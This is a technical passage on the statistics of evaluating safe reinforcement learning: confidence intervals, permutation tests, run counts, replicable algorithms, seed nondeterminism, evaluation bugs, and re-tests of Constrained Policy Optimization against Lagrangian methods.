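The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a mean by resampling the data. A program draws n runs at random with replacement from the original n, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their mean. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the means as the 95% confidence interval. The program must draw whole runs with all their episodes, because drawing single episodes would treat episodes from the same run as independent.

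Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are very few runs. With three runs, such as Tetteh and Fleming's on the racing task, the chance of drawing the lowest one three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the interval always extends from the lowest run to the highest, in this case from 23.2 to 44.2. But if costs vary symmetrically around their true mean, three runs all fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so this nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. An interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for the small sample but assumes normally distributed costs, goes from about 1 to 60. Both intervals include the limit of 25, so these three runs are too few to tell whether the method is safe. The bootstrap also doesn't work when no run has any failures, because every resample then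 contains only zeros.

Researchers disagree about how many runs the bootstrap needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) combined scores from 26 Atari games and resampled the runs of each game separately. The resulting bootstrap confidence intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but good with as few as ten.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, put the minimum at 100 runs per algorithm and task. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 small tasks, treated the results as the truth, and simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, while Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm's interval at a time and used summaries less sensitive to extreme scores. These differences made their test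 harder to pass, which may explain much of the gap between their result and that of Agarwal and colleagues.

A permutation test checks whether two methods differ at all. If they don't, the method labels on the runs are interchangeable, so the test reassigns the labels in every possible way. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs of each method there are 20 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided test. Reaching 0.05 requires all three runs of one method to beat all three of the other. With four runs of each method, the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, and with five it is 1/252, or 0.004.

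To compare training methods, a permutation test must also permute results by training run rather than by episode. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, trains with five seeds per task and tests each on 10 to 50 episodes. It pairs the methods' results by seed and episode number and randomly flips the signs of the differences. With five pairs of runs, there would be only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be 0.03. With 50 to 250 pairs of episodes, the p-value can be far smaller, but all the differences from one seed involve the same two policies. A tiny p-value may therefore show only that these particular policies differ, and a new set of training runs could reverse the result.

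Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests. They argue that researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect, and that with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. They prefer to report an interval for the size of the difference, which is also more useful for a safety claim.

### How many runs it takes to detect a difference

Researchers can estimate the number of runs they need before they start. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained such calculations for reinforcement learning and warned that error rates can be wrong when the data do not fit a test's assumptions. For two methods whose results have the same standard deviation σ between runs, the number of runs of each method needed to detect a true difference Δ is

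$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, so each method needs about 15.7 σ²/Δ² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about five percentage points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a two-point gain takes 99.

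If the two sets of ten runs in Tetteh and Fleming's driving results were independent, the interval around their 12-point reduction in very costly episodes implies a standard deviation of roughly 10.6 points between runs. Detecting a 12-point reduction would then take about 13 runs of each method, but detecting the 4-point reduction suggested by their five accidental extra runs would take about 110. If the true reduction is 4 points, a replication with 13 runs of each method will miss it about five times out of six.

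Checking one method against a fixed limit, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with the same 80% chance of success, takes about 6.2 σ²/δ² runs, where δ is the distance between the true mean cost and the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and σ is 10. A method with a true mean cost of 15 needs about seven runs to show that it is safe, while one with a true mean of 24 needs about 620. Lagrangian methods steer cost towards the limit, so they tend to need many runs. A team could make its claim much easier to verify by training against a stricter limit than the one it reports.

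For a claim about two fixed policies, the calculation uses episodes instead of runs. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% failure rate takes about 4,700 test episodes per policy.

### The dispute over the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues studied a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. Most papers had used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. The team trained five algorithms 100 times each and repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have found. The medians varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. In one test, the team artificially raised an algorithm's scores and checked how many runs were needed to detect the improvement in the median. Detecting a 25% increase took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% increase took 100.

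They recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, calculated from the pooled scores of all runs and tasks. The interquartile mean has narrower confidence intervals and needs fewer runs because it averages the middle half of the scores, while the median depends on the scores of at most two tasks.

These are good reasons when comparing which method usually scores higher, but in a safety study the trimming can hide failures that aren't rare. Suppose 15 of 20 runs have a mean cost of 10 and five have a mean cost of 200. The ordinary mean is 57.5, but the interquartile mean is 10 because all five dangerous runs are in the top quarter, which it discards. With a limit of 25, a method that produces a dangerous policy a quarter of the time would appear safe. Jordan and colleagues similarly kept the ordinary mean because anyone who wants reliable algorithms needs a measure that includes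 the worst results.

The ordinary mean has wider intervals, but some of that width is real uncertainty about how often bad runs occur. Agarwal and colleagues also propose two other measures that suit safety better. One is a curve showing the share of runs above each score. If the scores are costs, the curve's height at the cost limit is the share of unsafe runs. The other, the optimality gap, averages how far scores fall short of a target and ignores any surplus, much as Safety Gym's violation score counts only cost above the limit. Agarwal and colleagues also ask authors to publish the result of every run, which lets readers calculate whichever summary they prefer. Corazza and colleagues plot all 50 runs of each method because a mean can hide groups of runs with very different outcomes.

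### Whether rigorous benchmarks are affordable

Jordan and colleagues argue that most researchers lack the computing power to run benchmarks that meet these standards. Well-known papers often use one, three or five runs, so reaching 100 would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. Even 100 runs left intervals about 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. Still more runs are needed if tasks are weighted so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights favour it. Finding the best algorithm could then take 1,000 runs or more per task, unless one algorithm performs best on every task.

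They conclude that benchmark results should not be the only evidence for a method. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, 91% included benchmarks, but only 35% included experiments on how an algorithm works. They would like to see more of these experiments, which can suit any budget. Such experiments could explain why a safety method succeeds or fails, but someone deciding whether to use a policy would still need to know its failure rate.

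Faster simulation makes it more practical to do enough runs and test episodes. *CRAX* runs the physics on graphics processors and reaches 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety-Gymnasium on comparable tasks. All its experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. On its robot-arm task, one standard training run of 500 million steps takes 13 minutes, so 100 runs would take about 22 hours. At its top speed, around a million steps per second, the 30,000 test episodes needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about half a minute.

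The benchmark's creators also measured how much extra runs narrow the 95% interval. On average, it extended 90% of the mean on either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and then narrowed slowly. They chose ten runs for their main results. On the hardest tasks, however, the interval still extended about 30% of the mean on either side with 20 runs, because training occasionally failed altogether. An interval for the average score also gives little information about how often training fails, and estimating that rate takes many more runs.

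Fast simulation does not help with physical robots, and it may not help for long in simulation either. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power will solve the problem, because much uncertainty remained even on 40-year-old video games. Jordan and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for large systems and for rankings of many methods. It is already practical to check a claim that one method stays well below its limit on one fast task.

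### Algorithms that produce the same policy twice

The methods so far measure variation between runs. A branch of learning theory tries to remove it by designing algorithms that produce the same policy each time. Theorists call such algorithms "replicable", in a much stricter sense than other scientists do. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

$$\Pr_{S_1,S_2,r}\big[A(S_1;r)=A(S_2;r)\big]\ge 1-\rho$$

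Here S₁ and S₂ are independent sets of experience from the same environment, and r is the algorithm's internal randomness, which both runs share. Two teams that use the same random seed for the algorithm but collect their own data would therefore get exactly the same policy with probability at least 1 − ρ.

In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Eaton, Hussing and colleagues developed some of the first algorithms with this property. They use randomised rounding, a technique from earlier work on replicable statistics. Suppose two teams estimate the value of an action as 0.52 and 0.53. Both round to the nearest point on a grid spaced 0.2 apart, and the shared seed determines where the grid starts. They get different answers only if a boundary between two grid points falls between 0.52 and 0.53, which has a probability of 0.01/0.2, or 5%. A fixed grid would not work, because the true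 value might lie right on a boundary. A coarser grid makes agreement more likely but the estimates less accurate, so the teams need more data to get both agreement and accuracy.

The cost rises with the size of the task, because every estimate that affects the policy has to agree. Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data different guarantees require when the algorithm can sample any action in any state at will. N is the number of combinations of state and action:

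| Guarantee, in addition to a near-optimal policy | Data needed grows as |
|---|---|
| None | N |
| Same policy, with an efficient algorithm | N³ |
| Same policy, with computing time exponential in N | N² |
| Similar policies, without a shared seed | N |

For the two guarantees of an identical policy, the data needed also grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the chance of disagreement, so reducing ρ from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as much data.

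An agent that has to explore cannot sample states at will, and chance may lead two runs to different states. The best earlier bound on the data needed in this setting grew as S⁷A⁷, for S states and A actions. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, reduced it to S²A for tasks with short episodes. Their algorithm first identifies a set of states that are easy to reach and important for the reward, then learns a policy on them. It makes only this set replicable, rather than the whole exploration process. With 1,000 states and four actions, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, S⁷A⁷ is about 10²⁵ and S²A is four million. Ordinary learning needs about SA, or 4,000. Hopkins and colleagues also proved that any replicable algorithm needs data growing at least as S², so some of the extra data is unavoidable. Their S²A algorithm is too slow to run on large problems,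 and their efficient version needs about S³A.

These results apply to tasks with a limited number of separate states, not to tasks such as controlling a robot from continuous sensor readings. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extended the guarantee to tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. For agents that explore, the amount of data in their proof grows as d⁵⁶, which is impractical even for two features. Much less data was enough in a pole-balancing experiment, where separate runs learned identical weights from a fraction of an existing dataset. They also rounded the outputs of neural networks that play two Atari games, although their proof doesn't cover neural networks. Combined with regularisation, which discourages large weights, rounding made separately trained agents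 choose the same action more often without lowering their scores.

If two teams share a seed and get identical policies, their expected costs are identical too, so any remaining difference between their safety figures comes from the test episodes. But these guarantees concern reward and include no cost limit, so two runs could agree on the same unsafe policy. On the Atari game Breakout, rounding without regularisation produced agents that agreed but played badly.

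## Controlled reruns of the same training setup

To calculate how many runs a study needs, researchers first estimate how much runs vary by training the same method repeatedly and changing as little as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) did this for reward, training a simulated two-legged runner ten times with one algorithm and changing only the seed. The runs were then averaged in two groups of five, and a t-test found a significant difference between the two learning curves (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will give very different averages by chance, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do.

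Settings and code also changed the results. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units each to layers of 400 and 300 units, the runner's average return fell from 2,201 to −1,180. Three public implementations of another algorithm, run with the same settings, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task.

### Twenty runs of every method

The largest set of reruns that includes safety costs comes from *CRAX*. It covers seven safe training methods and plain PPO on the easiest level of eight tasks. In some tasks, a small robot drives to goals, circles a point or pushes a block. In others, a humanoid, a walker, a six-legged spider or a robot arm has to move without breaking a rule. *CRAX* runs each method 20 times per task, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each.

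In this experiment, going from two runs to five narrowed the average 95% interval from ±90% of the mean to ±22%. If the spread between runs had been known in advance, the interval would have narrowed by only about a third. It narrowed more presumably because two or three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. With two runs, the interval for the spider extended 382% of the mean on either side. With ten, the interval still extended around 30% for the spider, the walker and the block-pushing robot, but only about 5% for driving to goals or circling. Using the same number of runs for every task would waste computing on some and leave others with too few.

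Three runs gave a narrower interval than all 20 on two tasks, the robot arm and block pushing. An interval is calculated from the spread of the observed runs, so it is too narrow when those runs happen to agree. If results are normally distributed, three runs have a standard deviation less than half the true one about 22% of the time, compared with 9% for five runs and about 1% for ten. Occasional failures make this worse. If one run in five never learns the task, a set of three runs will contain no failures about half the time, and its interval will then reflect only successful training.

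Using three training runs is still common in published work. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies from recorded data and tested three runs per task on 20 episodes each. They describe their method as the only one in the comparison to meet the cost limit on all eight main tasks. On one of these tasks, which involved a flying drone, its average cost was 0.68 ± 1.18, where the limit is 1 and the second number is the standard deviation over the three runs. Since costs cannot be negative, these two figures nearly determine the individual results. Two runs had a cost of about zero and the third had about twice the limit, so one of the three policies was clearly unsafe even though the average met the limit.

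Even ten runs may not be enough to establish whether a method meets a safety limit when its mean cost is close to that limit. In the main *CRAX* results, which cover three difficulty levels of each task, the standard Lagrangian method was safe on 23 of 24 tasks. On the other, its mean cost was 25.3 against a limit of 25. FOCOPS, a method that restricts how far each update can move the policy, failed on four tasks, two of them with a cost of 25.1. A 5% interval around a cost of 25 extends more than one unit on either side, so another ten runs could easily reverse these three narrow failures.

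### How one training setting changed the ranking

PPO learns by making actions that worked well more likely. Its clip range, ε, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a certain factor in one round of updates. With ε = 0.3, the incentive to raise a probability ends at 1.3 times its old value, and with ε = 0.1, at 1.1 times. Three of the safe methods in *CRAX* are built on PPO and inherit this setting, although it has nothing to do with safety. The first is the standard Lagrangian method. The second adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a controller that also responds to past costs and to how fast cost is changing. The third, P3O, increases a penalty while cost is over the limit. FOCOPS does not use the clip range.

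The block-pushing results below are averages of three runs of 300 million steps. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Method | ε = 0.3 (default) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| Lagrangian with controller | 31.4 / 25.2 | 75.3 / 24.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 66.7 / 25.4 | 82.1 / 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (no clip range) | 50.3 / 24.2 | 50.3 / 24.2 | 50.3 / 24.2 |

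FOCOPS has the highest reward at the default setting and the lowest at the other two. Among methods with a cost below 25, the highest reward belongs to FOCOPS in the first column, the Lagrangian method with a controller in the second, and the standard Lagrangian method in the third. The differences among the three PPO-based methods at ε = 0.1 are too small to be meaningful with three runs, especially on a task where three runs had already proved misleading. But reward more than doubled for all three methods, which is unlikely to be chance.

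The default came from a software library whose settings had been tuned for walking without safety constraints, and the main comparison used it throughout. FOCOPS's lead on this task is therefore weak evidence of which method is better at safe learning. FOCOPS's own settings were not ideal either, since changing one raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in longer runs, but that is still below what the others achieved with a smaller clip range. The effect on the ranking was weaker on the other two tasks. All three PPO-based methods narrowly passed FOCOPS on the goal task, but only P3O did so on the robot arm task.

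Unlike most general settings, the safety mechanism's own settings sometimes had a large effect on cost. PPOSauté, which keeps the agent informed of its remaining cost budget, had costs of 84 to 102 with one discount applied to that budget and at most 11.4 with another. On another drone task, Chemingui and colleagues found that raising the maximum penalty multiplier from 2 to 5 reduced cost from 13 times the limit to about a quarter of the limit.

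The *CRAX* tables also contain an unplanned comparison. On the robot-arm task, P3O with default settings and 500 million steps had an average reward of 31.4 over three runs in one experiment and 98.6 over ten runs in the main results. All five methods in both experiments scored higher in the main results, so chance is probably not the only reason. *CRAX* describes its scores as coming from 128 test episodes of the final policy in one place and from training episodes in another. If the two experiments used different kinds of episode, that could explain part of the gap.

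In a final test, *CRAX* compares training a four-legged robot under the same speed limit in its own simulator and in the older Safety-Gymnasium, with ten runs in each. Both sets of runs reached a return near 3,000 with costs around 25, but the CRAX runs levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and the Safety-Gymnasium runs after 1.9 million. The two programs also differed in how they calculate contacts, limit actions and size their networks, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gap.

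### Two sets of runs with the same configuration

Tetteh and Fleming reran a complete safety comparison. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward of a Lagrangian method. During training, CLIP, a ready-made model that matches images to text, compares every fourth picture of the road with sentences such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The bonus is larger when the picture resembles descriptions of safe driving. The car never receives the pictures.

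They tested this on three MetaDrive levels with increasingly dense traffic and larger maps. Five more runs per level were meant to test a modification but never applied it, so they provide a second set with the same configuration. A catastrophe is an episode with a cost above 100, four times the limit.

| Level | Runs per method | Catastrophe rate without bonus | With bonus | 95% interval for the change, in points | With bonus, second set |
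|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 | 25.2% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 | 21.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 | 27.6% |

The two sets of runs with the bonus differ by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points. Permutation tests on the runs gave p-values between 0.29 and 0.54, so gaps of this size are unremarkable when one method is trained twice. They are still large enough to change the conclusion on the medium level, where the bonus would seem to make driving slightly more dangerous based on the first set and safer based on the second.

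Across all 15 runs with the bonus, the catastrophe rate on the hard level is 22.1%, a reduction of 9.5 points. This estimate uses more of the evidence than the headline figure of 12.2 points. Four seeds appear in both sets, but reusing them did not bring the results closer together. Their catastrophe rate was 23.0% in the first set and 34.5% in the second.

### Counting episodes or counting runs

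The ten runs without the bonus on the hard level show how much the unit of analysis matters. Tetteh and Fleming tested each on 50 episodes and found catastrophe rates of 26, 22, 60, 14, 34, 44, 24, 26, 34 and 32%. The average is 31.6%. Treating all 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.316\times 0.684}{500}}\approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. The standard deviation of the ten rates is 12.9 points, so with runs as the unit the standard error is

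$$\frac{12.9}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 4.1\ \text{points}$$

If every policy had the same true rate, tests of 50 episodes would produce a standard deviation of only about 6.6 points between runs. The rest of the observed variation comes from real differences between the policies. The 500 episodes therefore provide about as much evidence about the training method as 130 independent ones would.

The choice of unit also affects the comparison with the bonus. The reduction of 12.2 points is about 4.5 standard errors if episodes are the unit, which would be overwhelming evidence, but only 2.4 if runs are, which is moderate evidence. Tetteh and Fleming used runs for the intervals in their main comparison, as the statistical methods described earlier require.

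They also report that nine of ten seeds had a lower catastrophe rate with the bonus. Matching runs by seed makes a comparison more precise only if seeds that are lucky for one method tend to be lucky for the other. Here, seeds that were lucky for one method tended slightly to be unlucky for the other, so matching raised the standard error of the reduction from 5.0 to 5.7 points.

Neither calculation accounts for the choice of test episodes, since every run was tested on the same 50 driving scenarios. On the racing task, the researchers tested some saved policies on two sets of 50 episodes. Three policies from one method had a mean cost of 39.6 on the first set and 22.6 on the second, so with a limit of 25, the method failed the first test and passed the second with the same policies.

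### When a simulator does not follow its seed

A seed can only reproduce an episode if it controls everything random in the simulator. Tetteh and Fleming found several ways in which it did not:

- MetaDrive can generate new traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario number. Two tests of "the same" scenario then share a map but have different cars on it.
- A MetaDrive simulator that runs several episodes in a row retains some of its state, so an episode's result can depend on the episodes before it.
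- Bullet Safety-Gym, as mentioned earlier, ignores the seed when it sets starting positions, so two policies cannot face the same test episodes.

For MetaDrive, the researchers held the traffic fixed during testing and started a new simulator for every episode. Five repeated episodes then had identical returns, costs and lengths. Training still used random traffic for variety. For Bullet, the researchers could only reduce the effect of chance, so they tested each policy on 200 episodes instead of 50. The bonus made almost no difference there, with catastrophe rates of 13.2% without it and 12.7% with it.

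An earlier evaluation of the driving policies used random traffic and a shared simulator, with 20 episodes per run. The bonus then appeared to reduce the catastrophe rate on the medium level from 41.0% to 26.0%, but this improvement disappeared under the final procedure. On the hard level, the apparent reduction grew from 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. The seeding faults may explain only part of these differences, because the policies, the pool of scenarios and, on the hard level, the number of runs also changed. Still, a replication that copied the training code but not the test procedure could lead to different conclusions on two of the three levels.

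### How the choice of baseline reversed a result

On the racing task, the conclusion depended on which version of the ordinary Lagrangian method was the baseline. One version matched the new method's main training settings. The other made 10 update passes per round of training instead of 40, started with a multiplier of 0 instead of 0.001, and used different seeds.

| Policy | Runs | Catastrophe rate, 20 episodes per run | Mean cost, 50 episodes per run |
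|---|---|---|---|
| With bonus | 5 | 8.0% | 22.1 |
| Matched baseline | 2 | 2.5% | 10.7 |
| Unmatched baseline | 3 | 18.3% | 108.6 |

The bonus appears to reduce the catastrophe rate by 10.3 points compared with the unmatched baseline, but to increase it by 5.5 points compared with the matched one. A permutation test on cost favoured the new method over the unmatched baseline with p = 0.018, the smallest value possible with five runs against three. The two groups do differ, but the test cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the other settings. Two matched runs are also too few to conclude with confidence that the bonus increases catastrophes, and Tetteh and Fleming treat the comparison as uninformative about safety.

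### Why the same seed can produce a different run

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not every calculation. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of their sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. Different processor models and software versions may also divide the work differently or use another algorithm for the same operation.

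In reinforcement learning, such a difference can grow because the policy collects its own training data. A change in the last digit of one network weight slightly alters the steering, until the car touches a barrier it would otherwise have narrowly missed. The two runs then record different costs, update their networks differently and drive to different places. A difference of one part in ten million needs to double only about 23 times to become as large as the number itself. Rounding and parallel hardware can also make language models give different answers to the same prompt.

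Tetteh and Fleming measured the combined effect on the racing task. Besides the five pairs of reruns whose costs diverged during training, they trained two complete sets with the same five seeds and the same configuration on the hardest track. The table shows the training cost, averaged over the last ten epochs of each run:

| Seed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
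| 456 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 17.4 | 12.7 |
| Mean | 22.5 | 17.9 |

With seed 456, cost is far above the limit of 25 in the first set and well below it in the second. Four runs in the first set are within the limit, compared with five in the second. If cost is taken from the last epoch alone, only three runs in the second set are within the limit, so which set has more such runs depends on the averaging rule.

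These experiments do not separate the possible causes because the researchers did not test hardware, software versions or the order of arithmetic individually. The runs used a shared cluster with several models of graphics processor, which could have contributed. The researchers advise anyone reproducing the study to try to match the averages over seeds and their intervals, not any individual training curve. Publishing the seeds is still useful because it shows which runs the researchers did and lets others check whether any were omitted.

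### Mistakes that reruns repeat

Reruns measure how much a result varies under one procedure. If the procedure contains a mistake, every rerun can repeat it, and close agreement makes the wrong figure look more reliable. In the driving experiments, for example, one modification never took effect, but its runs finished normally and produced plausible catastrophe rates. Further runs of the same code would have done the same.

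The MetaDrive tests also reused training scenarios. Their seeds ran from 10000 to 10049, apparently separate from the 10,000 training scenarios, but the program divided each seed by 10,000 and used the remainder, so it tested scenarios 0 to 49 from the training pool. More reruns would not have corrected the false impression that the policies had faced new roads. In the racing experiments, one run had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including that policy raised its method's mean cost from 21.6 to 117.1 and its catastrophe rate from 6.0% to 20.7%. Tetteh and Fleming excluded it from their averages.

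Cost can be a poor measure of safety even when the code is correct. On the hard driving level, 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it, so some of the apparent safety gain may come from cars that did very little. The problem was clearer on the racing task, where no car finished a stage. Across six methods, mean cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, mostly because the two methods that drove furthest also collided most. Distance did not explain all of the variation, since the other four methods travelled similar distances but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5. More runs would make each cost estimate more precise, but determining whether a low cost meant careful driving required measuring distance separately.

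## Independent re-tests of published safe reinforcement learning methods

A team that reruns its own experiment normally keeps the same code, tasks and settings. Other teams change some or all of these, so their results can disagree with the published one in different ways. A reproduction fails when the original code and data do not give the published figure. A replication fails when new code or new runs give an inconsistent result under the original conditions. A published result can also be correct under those conditions but not hold on other tasks or with another cost limit, in which case it supports a narrower claim than readers may have assumed.

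### What CPO promised in 2017

The clearest disagreement concerns Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented the method as a way to keep a policy close to the cost limit throughout training. A Lagrangian method changes its multiplier gradually, so cost can stay over the limit until the multiplier is large enough. CPO instead calculates the penalty on cost from scratch at each update.

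For each update, the program collects episodes with the current policy. It uses them to estimate the policy's cost J_c and how return and cost would respond to small changes in the network's weights. It then looks for the change x that solves

$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c+b^\top x\le d,\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x\le\delta$$

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost, H measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy's actions, and δ caps the size of the step. If no permitted step brings the estimated cost within the limit, the program takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

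Achiam and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealised version of this update, without the straight-line approximations. The new policy's discounted cost exceeds the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and a typical δ of 0.01, this comes to 1,400ε. A cost of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of only 100, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. The case for CPO therefore rests mainly on experiments.

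In Achiam and colleagues' experiments on simulated control tasks, CPO increased reward while approximately satisfying the constraints, and it appeared to enforce them better than a Lagrangian method. The comparison was qualitative and, according to Ray and colleagues, favoured methods whose cost curves had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Achiam and colleagues also trained a failure predictor, a model that estimates whether the agent is about to enter an unsafe state, and used its output to adjust the cost.

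### The Safety Gym result

Achiam was also one of two lead authors on the 2019 Safety Gym paper, which tested CPO on 18 tasks with three training runs each. CPO extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a training method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The closest comparison is therefore with a Lagrangian method that also uses TRPO. The scores below are normalised as described earlier, so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

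| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO's average violation of the cost limit was 59% of PPO's, although PPO had no information about cost. CPO's violation was also about half of TRPO's, while adding a Lagrange multiplier to TRPO reduced its violation by 98%. Ray and colleagues state that this contradicts the 2017 result.

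Chance is unlikely to explain the ranking, since each method had 54 runs. The ranking also does not depend on the hardest robot, a four-legged walker on which CPO's violation was 1.065. CPO's violations on the two simpler robots were 0.353 and 0.361, so its average without the walker would be 0.36, still more than ten times that of either Lagrangian method.

The Lagrangian methods had low costs but also much lower returns. CPO's return was more than twice theirs, and on the walker, the PPO-based Lagrangian method had a normalised return of 0.0. A robot can stay within the cost limit by barely attempting the task. On the simplest robot, however, the TRPO-based Lagrangian method had a violation of 0.014 with a return of 0.565, so its safety there did not come from inaction.

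### Why the results might differ

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, and infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. CPO's update treats cost as a linear function of the policy's weights. If the true cost curves upwards, a policy that should land exactly on the limit will land above it. The next update starts afresh and makes the same kind of error, so cost can settle above the limit. A Lagrange multiplier rises as long as measured cost is too high, which gradually corrects a persistent error. This would explain why the Lagrangian methods worked despite their own approximation errors, although Ray and colleagues did not test the explanation separately.

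Developers of competing methods had a reason to emphasise CPO's faults, but their diagnosis agrees with the one from Safety Gym. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), CPO's approximations often produce updates that break the constraint, and the recovery steps can waste data. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced a method designed to ensure that the optimization problem at each update has a solution.

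The 2019 experiments also left out the failure predictor. If its output raises the cost of states that precede an accident, a policy that meets the limit on the adjusted cost keeps the real cost below that limit by some margin. Removing the predictor could therefore have made CPO less safe. Ray and colleagues report no runs with the predictor, so the size of this effect is unknown. The missing predictor would not explain why the Lagrangian methods succeeded, since they had no predictor either.

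Tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that the results do not show the best that each can do. A violation 33 times as high as a competitor's is a large gap for tuning to explain, but changing a single setting reversed the ranking of methods on one *CRAX* task. The Lagrangian method in the 2017 paper may also have had poor settings. Achiam worked on both studies, so the 2019 team is unlikely to have misunderstood CPO. Achiam later co-developed an improved Lagrangian method.

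The Safety Gym experiment used new tasks and a modified method, so it was not a reproduction. The 2017 figures could all be correct even though the broader claim that CPO enforces constraints better than Lagrangian methods failed. To separate the possible causes, a team could run CPO with and without the predictor on both sets of tasks, alongside a Lagrangian method tuned with equal effort.

### CPO in later benchmarks

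Later results suggest that the answer depends on the task. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results for a public library of safe reinforcement learning methods, tested on Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25. In the six velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid must move fast without breaking a speed limit. The eight navigation tasks resemble the task with the robot among the hazard zones.

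| Method | Velocity tasks with mean cost within the limit | Navigation tasks with mean cost within the limit | Average cost on navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 40.1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 32.6 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 28.7 |

On the navigation tasks, CPO again had the highest costs of the three methods. Applying Safety Gym's violation formula to these mean costs gives 0.16 for CPO, 0.05 for the PPO-based method and 0.03 for the TRPO-based one. The ranking is the same as in 2019, but the gap is much smaller than on the two simpler Safety Gym robots. Nearly half of CPO's score comes from one task, where even PPO was not very far over the limit.

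The number of tasks within the limit is less reliable than these averages. The TRPO-based method failed two navigation tasks with mean costs of 25.1 and 26.0. The PPO-based method had a mean cost of 47.9 on one task, with a standard deviation of 103.3, so whether it passes can depend on a few very bad results.

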